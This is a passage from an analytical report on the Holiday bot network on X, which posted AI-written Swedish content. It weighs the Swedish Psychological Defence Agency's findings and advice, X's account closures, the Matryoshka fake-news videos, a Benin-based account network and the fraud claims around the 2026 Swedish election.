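The agency worked with the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) and alerted X to the network. PTS coordinates the application of the EU's Digital Services Act in Sweden and monitors compliance. X concluded that the accounts broke its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and closed all of them in summer 2026.

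The Digital Services Act places special duties on very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must regularly assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The assessment must cover deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Platforms must also let users report illegal content. The Act does not make disinformation illegal in general or require platforms to delete every fake account.

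The European Commission supervises these risk duties and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X has its EU base in Ireland, so PTS itself has little power to punish the company. In the Holiday case, PTS could offer an official channel and its standing as a regulator, but the decision to close the accounts rested on X's own rules. A platform can rewrite such rules or enforce them less strictly, and the Act limits that freedom only indirectly, through the duty to manage risk.

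X's decision to close the accounts is the most useful outside check on the agency's findings. The company can see login data and other information that outsiders cannot, and it agreed that the accounts were inauthentic and coordinated. It did not need to decide whether a state had paid for them, so the closure is not evidence that one did.

The evidence on how well X deals with such networks is mixed. NATO StratCom COE's tests found that X removed a higher share of inauthentic accounts than most other platforms. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported in August 2026 that X had also acted on its own findings. But Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* found that X acted against content from Matryoshka, an operation that also targeted the Swedish election, only after the content had spread and researchers had flagged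 it. InternetUA's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report about another bot network found before the election, states that X had acted against fewer than 1% of the accounts that researchers had documented earlier.

Researchers had publicly and repeatedly reported that other network, so outside reports alone do not guarantee action. A platform may be more likely to act when a state agency and a regulator approach it together, and 1,200 accounts are easier to review than many thousands. This one successful case shows that a network can be closed completely when the platform cooperates, but not which of these factors mattered.

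When accounts are closed, the supplier also has to replace them. New accounts are easy to create, but ten-year-old ones have to be bought or stolen. This may still be a small expense for a company that sells accounts by the thousand. Holiday's operators also had more than a year between the renaming in spring 2025 and the network's removal, which was enough time to learn how to write for a Swedish audience, and they keep that knowledge.

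### Attention and influence

The agency reports that Holiday's posts on X received more views and likes in 2026 than in 2025, and that real Swedish users replied to them. One likely reason is that the accounts had begun to reply to people with large followings. An unknown account can reach many readers this way because its replies appear below posts they already wanted to read.

The agency presents no evidence that Holiday changed anyone's opinion or vote. More attention does not necessarily mean more influence, since a person may see a post without reading it, or reply because they disagree with it. Evidence of influence would be hard to collect because the agency would need to know what people thought before and after they saw the posts, and to compare them with similar people who had not seen them.

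The agency publishes a map of posts on X from one day in spring 2026, coloured by whether their tone was negative, positive or neutral, and says it shows the network's polarising effect on several discussions. The map can show where the accounts were active and what tone they used, but not that they made other people more hostile. The operators chose topics that were already trending, and people were probably already arguing about many of them. To test whether the network had a polarising effect, the agency would have to compare these discussions with similar ones without Holiday accounts, or track the tone of real users before and after the accounts arrived.

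Figures from other networks suggest that Holiday's reach may have been modest. VPNCentral, summarising an analysis by Two Six Technologies, reports that a typical inauthentic account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. At that rate, 50,000 posts would have brought Holiday roughly 1,000 to 17,000 engagements. The comparison is rough because Two Six studied different accounts. Two Six also found about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year that had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 engagements per post. Holiday's Swedish accounts, which had few followers, do not fit that pattern.

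A network like Holiday could do harm without changing anyone's opinion. A politician or official who suddenly receives many hostile replies may avoid a subject, or conclude that the public is angrier than it is. Journalists who use X to judge the public mood can make the same mistake. Holiday's part in pile-ons makes these risks plausible, and the agency is right to take them seriously, but the agency gives no example of a Swedish organisation changing its behaviour because of the network.

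### Warning signs and advice to organisations

The agency tells the public to watch for accounts with few followers and obviously AI-generated profile pictures, text that reads like machine translation, and bland profiles with numbers and random letters in the name. It gives organisations much the same list, along with the more general advice it gives individuals to check sources before sharing.

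These signs fit Holiday better in 2025 than in 2026, because polished Swedish with sarcasm and humour does not look like machine translation. The agency acknowledges that AI-driven accounts are sometimes hard to identify. Readers can still use the signs to spot crude bots, but those who find none may wrongly decide that an account is genuine.

Failure to understand context used to be another clue. *Ordinary Outrage*, a study by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes AI personas that responded to a Peruvian police video of an officer dressed as the Grinch during a drug raid. They posted 28 messages within minutes, and none engaged with the joke. The speed and number of the messages exposed the network as much as the failure to engage with the joke did, and those clues may last longer as models get better at humour.

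The agency's advice to public bodies and other organisations relies more on such patterns:

- Learn the normal level of activity in the organisation's own channels, such as the usual number of followers, likes, comments and mentions per post over a given period.
- Monitor the channels continuously and look for deviations, for example a very large rise in comments that nothing else explains.
- Look for many accounts that use similar names, pictures or wording about the same thing at the same time.
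- Decide on a policy for inauthentic behaviour beforehand, and know the rules of the platforms that the organisation uses.
- Consider reporting posts that break those rules to the platform, report suspected crimes to the police, and contact the agency for support if a foreign actor may be responsible.

Measuring normal activity is sensible because it makes a sudden rise in hostile comments visible, however well a machine writes Swedish. It works best against concentrated attacks, such as the pile-ons that Holiday joined, and less well against a network that spreads its posts thinly. Over a year of activity, Holiday averaged about 140 posts a day across all topics and countries, and a single municipality might have seen one or two of them. Accounts that take opposite sides and vary their wording also make searching for similar messages less effective.

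Real anger produces the same kind of peak. If a municipality closes a school, hundreds of parents may complain on the same evening, some from accounts with few followers and no proper picture. An official who dismisses them as bots harms democracy in the way the agency wants to prevent, and gains an excuse much like the liar's dividend. The agency partly guards against this by telling organisations to look for other explanations first. It also notes that isolated bot accounts appear in almost every feed and call for a coordinated response only in larger numbers. But it doesn't specify how many accounts that means, or estimate how often its warning signs point to real people.

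The Riksbank's discovery is encouraging evidence for training, but it is a single case, and a central bank has more staff and expertise than most municipalities. An unknown number of other organisations may have seen Holiday's accounts without recognising them. The strongest argument for the advice is that no single organisation sees enough of a thinly spread network to understand it. The Riksbank found the first accounts, but the agency had to connect them with the others before anyone could ask X to close the whole network.

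## The 2026 election: the assessment, the advice and what happened

Sweden voted on 13 September 2026, in its first general election since joining NATO. X had already closed the Holiday accounts by then. Before the vote, the Psychological Defence Agency named Russia as the main threat, but it did not regard Swedish elections as a current priority for Russian influence. It estimated that foreign actors had aimed significantly less influence directly at Sweden over the past year than in 2022 and 2023, when the country faced two major campaigns. The agency added that this could change rapidly.

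The assessment rests largely on Russia's motives. Russia mainly wants to influence support for Ukraine, and Swedes broadly agree on that support, so an election campaign offers Russia few divisions to exploit. This may explain why Sweden could expect a quieter election than other countries near Russia, which the Psychological Defence Agency found particularly vulnerable in 2025. But the agency says on its election page that interference may also aim to lower turnout, discredit candidates or weaken confidence in the electoral process.

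The agency published no figures for its comparison with 2022 and 2023, so outsiders cannot check how large the fall was. The Holiday network was active against Sweden during the calmer period, but the agency has not named the state behind it, so readers cannot tell whether it was part of the Russian threat.

Other authorities described the general threat in more serious terms. *Dimensionerande hotbildsbeskrivning valen 2026*, the threat description from the Election Authority (Valmyndigheten), cites the Security Service and the Psychological Defence Agency as expecting malign influence, cyberattacks and vandalism to continue through the election period. In March, the Security Service had called the threat to Swedish society elevated, according to *Svenske myndigheder* (2026), a report by the Danish news outlet B.T. A country can face an elevated general threat even if disrupting its election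 is not a high priority for Russia.

### What the agency expected AI to change

In its assessment, the agency repeats that AI makes influence campaigns technically easier to carry out and messages easier to tailor to specific groups. It also claims, more boldly, that AI-generated images and videos can reach a very wide audience without a bot network because ordinary users share them.

For example, *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a fake video from the war in Iran that showed missiles falling on Tel Aviv. Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared it in March 2026. Hundreds of accounts shared the clip, and tens of thousands of people watched it. Such success seems to be unusual for Russia, however. Hybrid CoE found that most AI-assisted pro-Russian campaigns had failed to reach a significant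 number of real users without artificial amplification.

On its page about AI and elections, the Psychological Defence Agency says that foreign actors, above all Russia, increasingly use AI-generated material to influence Europe. Hybrid CoE's paper broadly supports this. Russia-linked networks have used AI tools since at least 2022, for profile pictures, translated articles, cloned voices and videos of fake experts. In spring 2024 a network of more than 40 accounts used text-to-speech software to spread pro-Kremlin messages about Ukraine and the European Parliament elections. Since early 2025 Russia-linked actors have also tried to influence the data that chatbots learn from.

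The paper has no year-by-year count, so it cannot show how fast Russian use is growing. Many of Russia's methods remain rudimentary. Hybrid CoE stopped collecting data in September 2025, a year before the Swedish election. One of the agency's senior analysts contributed to the work, so the two organisations' agreement is not entirely independent.

AI-generated election material also comes from sources other than foreign states. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based scientific consortium, catalogued incidents involving generative AI in the national elections of 2024. Its *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024* attributes 20% of the incidents to foreign actors and 25% to political candidates and parties, and lists 46% as having no known source. The agency can act only against foreign influence, but a voter who sees a suspicious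 video usually cannot know where it came from.

### Repetition, pictures and AI slop

The agency says studies show that repeated exposure makes information seem truer, even when it may be false. It names no studies, but psychologists have documented the effect for decades. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average truth rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the new statements showed no similar rise.

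Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested actual fake-news headlines in 2018. Seeing a headline just once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it.

The agency also warns that a false headline is more credible with a realistic image that appears to confirm it. Newman and colleagues found in 2012 that a picture can make a claim more believable even when it is not evidence for the claim. They showed people celebrities' names, some with a photograph of the person at work, and asked some participants whether each celebrity was alive and others whether each was dead. For unfamiliar names, the photograph made people more likely to accept either claim. The experiment supports the agency's general point, but it used ordinary photographs, which propagandists could already take from other events, so it does not show how much AI adds.

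AI slop is cheap, low-quality AI-generated material produced in bulk. The agency argues that it can influence people without looking real, because low costs let an operator publish more of it, people then see it more often, and familiar claims start to seem true. The first steps are persuasive, but it is less certain that familiarity would make slop seem true. In the 2018 experiments, repetition did not make people believe wholly implausible statements, such as the claim that the Earth is a perfect square, though later researchers have found some effect for implausible claims too. The same claim also has to be repeated, so a feed full of unrelated absurd pictures may not make any particular falsehood more believable.

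The agency's page also warns that AI services can give wrong answers about candidates or the electoral process. This could affect many voters, since one in ten people in Sweden, and one in four first-time voters, ask AI services about politics or social issues, according to Swedish Internet Foundation figures reported by Izvestia Ukraine (2026). The agency offers no test of how often chatbots get Swedish voting rules wrong. A mistake about where or when to vote could prevent someone from voting even without a foreign actor, but voters can easily check the correct information published by the Election Authority.

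### Advice to citizens and support for the media

The page on AI and elections and the Psychological Defence Agency's Holiday report give citizens largely overlapping advice:

- Be wary of material that upsets or frightens you, and remember that anyone can buy likes, views, comments and followers quickly and cheaply.
- Remember that images and videos can be entirely fabricated.
- Pause before sharing anything that arouses strong emotions.
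- Check the source. If in doubt, run a reverse image search or compare several credible sources.
- Look for confirmed information from public authorities, and supplement social media with television, traditional news media and podcasts. Use more than one social media platform.
- Be aware that AI allows senders to aim messages at you on the basis of your behaviour and interests.
- Report illegal content to the platform and suspected crimes, such as fraud, to the police.

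The Psychological Defence Agency's election pages offer more to public-sector and civil-society organisations than to news media. *Information influence and elections* describes talks and courses for these organisations, and an online Capabilities Portal gives public bodies guidance on preventing and managing malign influence. Under the national strategy, the agency trains newsrooms only when they ask.

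This restraint protects editorial independence, but it also leaves a gap, because foreign operators often impersonate news organisations. A newsroom whose logo appears on a fake video needs to find out quickly and issue a denial, and small newsrooms may not know they can ask for help.

### Whether people can spot fakes

Advice to look closely at pictures has not worked well. In 2021 Köbis and colleagues showed 210 people 16 short videos, half of them deepfakes. Participants classified about 58% correctly, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and overestimated their own ability. Paying them for correct answers did not help. The experiment is now too old to be more than weak evidence about today's video generators, but better generators are unlikely to have made the task easier.

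The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis by IPIE, which combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The meta-analysis suggests that people have become more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes. For AI-generated text, however, participants in more recent studies gave higher ratings for accuracy and credibility than those in earlier studies. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with IPIE, conclude that text is now the more immediate danger. They also conclude that the estimates are probably conservative, because most experiments used fixed passages rather than chatbots.

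The agency's election page therefore focuses too much on images. Its warning about realistic pictures is sound, but none of its main tips specifically covers well-written false text, which is also what Holiday mainly produced. Checking the source works for both text and images.

The same meta-analysis offers some support for the agency's strategy of informing people in advance. The most consistently effective measure was to give people corrective information, such as a short explanation of how AI generates content or a reminder that it makes errors, before they encountered the false material. According to Valenzuela and Herasimenka, this reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average credibility rating from people who had received such information would fall between the 33rd and 43rd percentile of ratings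 from those who had not. Labels had more variable effects, and a badly designed one could backfire.

These findings do not show that the agency's advice works. Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe under controlled conditions, where every participant in the relevant group received the information. A page on a government website mainly reaches people who look for it. Voters need to believe genuine news as well as reject fakes. Someone who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more of both, which increases the liar's dividend.

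AI could help deliver corrections to more people. In a research review presented in Uppsala University's *Generative AI in the fight against disinformation*, Thomas Nygren and colleagues describe how AI can refute misconceptions in conversation, give students feedback on source criticism and flag coordinated campaigns. These systems can also invent facts or mistake irony for misinformation, so the researchers call for human oversight and for teaching people to question AI answers.

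### Before polling day

In a poll that the agency published in early September, 64% of Swedish adults thought it very or quite likely that foreign actors would try to influence Sweden during the year, according to Euronews' *Sweden is preparing for AI-powered election interference* (2026). The poll question did not measure whether people expected these attempts to succeed or to target the election, so the result is compatible with the agency's view that Sweden was not a priority target.

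The Kremlin-linked bot network Matryoshka had already begun its first known campaign against Sweden on 18 and 19 August, according to the investigative news outlet The Insider, which used information from the monitoring project Antibot4Navalny. Seven fake videos appeared on X within an hour. One carried the logo of *Der Spiegel* and linked the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, to companies accused of laundering drug money and financing a paedophile network. Another imitated Euronews and claimed that German hackers had broken into BankID, Sweden's electronic identification system, to influence the election.

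A later report by The Insider described a second wave, in which the network targeted Kristersson together with the French politician Gabriel Attal. The material included fake front pages of the Swedish newspapers *Expressen* and *Svenska Dagbladet*, as well as false stories about illegal adoptions. One of the front pages showed the two politicians' faces on the bodies of cartoon characters.

These reports do not show that anyone used deepfakes of Swedish politicians. The Insider describes stolen logos, invented quotations and edited pictures, without attributing them to AI. AI may have played some part, since Hybrid CoE ranks Matryoshka among the most active users of deepfake video elsewhere. But the Swedish campaign's methods, especially its use of trusted news brands, would also have worked with ordinary editing software.

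There is no good evidence that the campaign moved votes. An Ipsos poll published on 25 August put the opposition bloc at 52.4% and Prime Minister Kristersson's bloc at 45.6%, but the preliminary election result was much closer, despite the attacks on him. Polls can change for many reasons, so this does not prove that the fakes failed, but it does not suggest that they succeeded either. Publicity also has a drawback, since leaked documents cited by Hybrid CoE show that Russian disinformation operators count attention from Western media as a measure of success.

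### The accounts in Benin

Just before the election, the non-profits Alliance4Europe and Trollrensics reported a much larger set of accounts. They found 8,505 X accounts based in Benin that matched the pattern of a network they had followed in earlier elections, according to InternetUA. Most of the accounts followed only, or almost only, Swedish users. Accounts from Nigeria formed the second-largest group. Extrapolating from research in other countries, a Trollrensics specialist estimated that the whole network had at least 80,000 accounts.

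Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* traces the network's earlier activity from the Dutch election of October 2025 to the Hungarian election of April 2026, where its accounts tried to make X's recommendation system promote pro-Orbán and pro-Russian content. If enough accounts follow, like or share a post, the system may treat it as popular and show it to more real users. In the Dutch case, some of the accounts had Dutch names and biographies, while many others were repurposed accounts that had supported Donald Trump's MAGA movement (Alliance4Europe, 2026).

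The researchers do not believe that the governments of Benin or Nigeria are responsible. They think the evidence points to a commercial service that anyone can hire, much like the supplier behind Holiday, but they have not identified the customer. The location data could be false, because Holiday's operators made their accounts appear to connect from Sweden. However, an operator who wanted to deceive Swedes would be unlikely to choose Benin as a false location, so the data is more likely to be genuine or something the operators neglected.

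Several thousand accounts that follow Swedish users are a sign of preparation but weak evidence of influence. The figure does not show how many promoted political posts, or how many real people saw those posts as a result. It also does not show that AI ran the accounts, since boosting a post requires no original text. The researchers called for further work on the network's scale, funding and influence in Sweden.

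X acted against fewer than 1% of the network's documented accounts. That figure covers its response to previous reports, not to the 8,505 accounts in Benin, which the researchers made public too late for X to do much before polling day. It is still a poor result after three election campaigns in twelve months, and contrasts sharply with the complete closure of Holiday.

### The agency's verdict and the fraud claims

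The agency gave its own assessment the day after the vote, in a joint statement with the National Cyber Security Centre. Karin Lönnheden, the agency's head of operations, said it had seen no extensive coordinated activity related to the conduct of the election from the actors it follows, according to Digi.no's Norwegian news report *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige*. John Billow, head of the cyber centre, reported no cyber incidents that had affected the vote.

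Some news reports made Lönnheden's statement sound more reassuring than it was. B.T. reported no attempts at foreign influence at all, which the Matryoshka videos contradict. Ålandstidningen's *Myndighet* (2026) was closer to the original in reporting no major cyberattacks or coordinated foreign campaigns. Lönnheden's wording does not rule out smaller operations, actors the agency does not follow or activity earlier in the campaign. A hired network with an unknown customer could fall into any of these categories. The statement fits the agency's forecast that Sweden was not a priority target, but one day was too short for a full investigation.

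The most widespread falsehoods and suspicions concerned the election itself. Claims of fraud had spread on social media for weeks before the vote. Nilsson (2026), in *Experts on “voter fraud” in Sweden*, reported on 11 September that experts saw no sign of deliberate fraud. People continued to discuss fraud after the election, partly because authorities were investigating suspected cases. By late September, these investigations covered Järva, Landskrona and Luleå, among other places. An open investigation does not prove fraud, but people who want to exaggerate the problem can cite it.

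The discussion also spread abroad. The Swedish Institute, a government agency that monitors how other countries see Sweden, counted about 100,000 posts in a debate dominated by claims of election fraud, according to Sweden Herald's *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts* (2026). Accounts critical of immigration, with millions of followers, drove the traffic. In less than three weeks, the debate produced about twice as many posts as Holiday had in more than a year.

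This supports the agency's claim that material can reach a wide audience without bot networks, although the reach came mainly from the accounts' existing followers rather than from AI. It also shows the limits of the agency's mandate. A foreign commentator who acts openly and doesn't work for a state may still harm confidence in a Swedish election by spreading an exaggerated story.

Some of the accounts may be less open about who they are. Gustafsson (2026) reports in *Experten* that the security expert Hanna Linderstål warned that the fraud messages could in the long run amount to cognitive warfare, the manipulation of how people think about the whole political system. AI makes it harder to know who is behind the accounts, and turnout could fall if more people believe that cheating makes voting pointless. Linderstål did not identify a foreign state behind the messages, and the agency's statement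 of 14 September came too early to settle whether one was involved.
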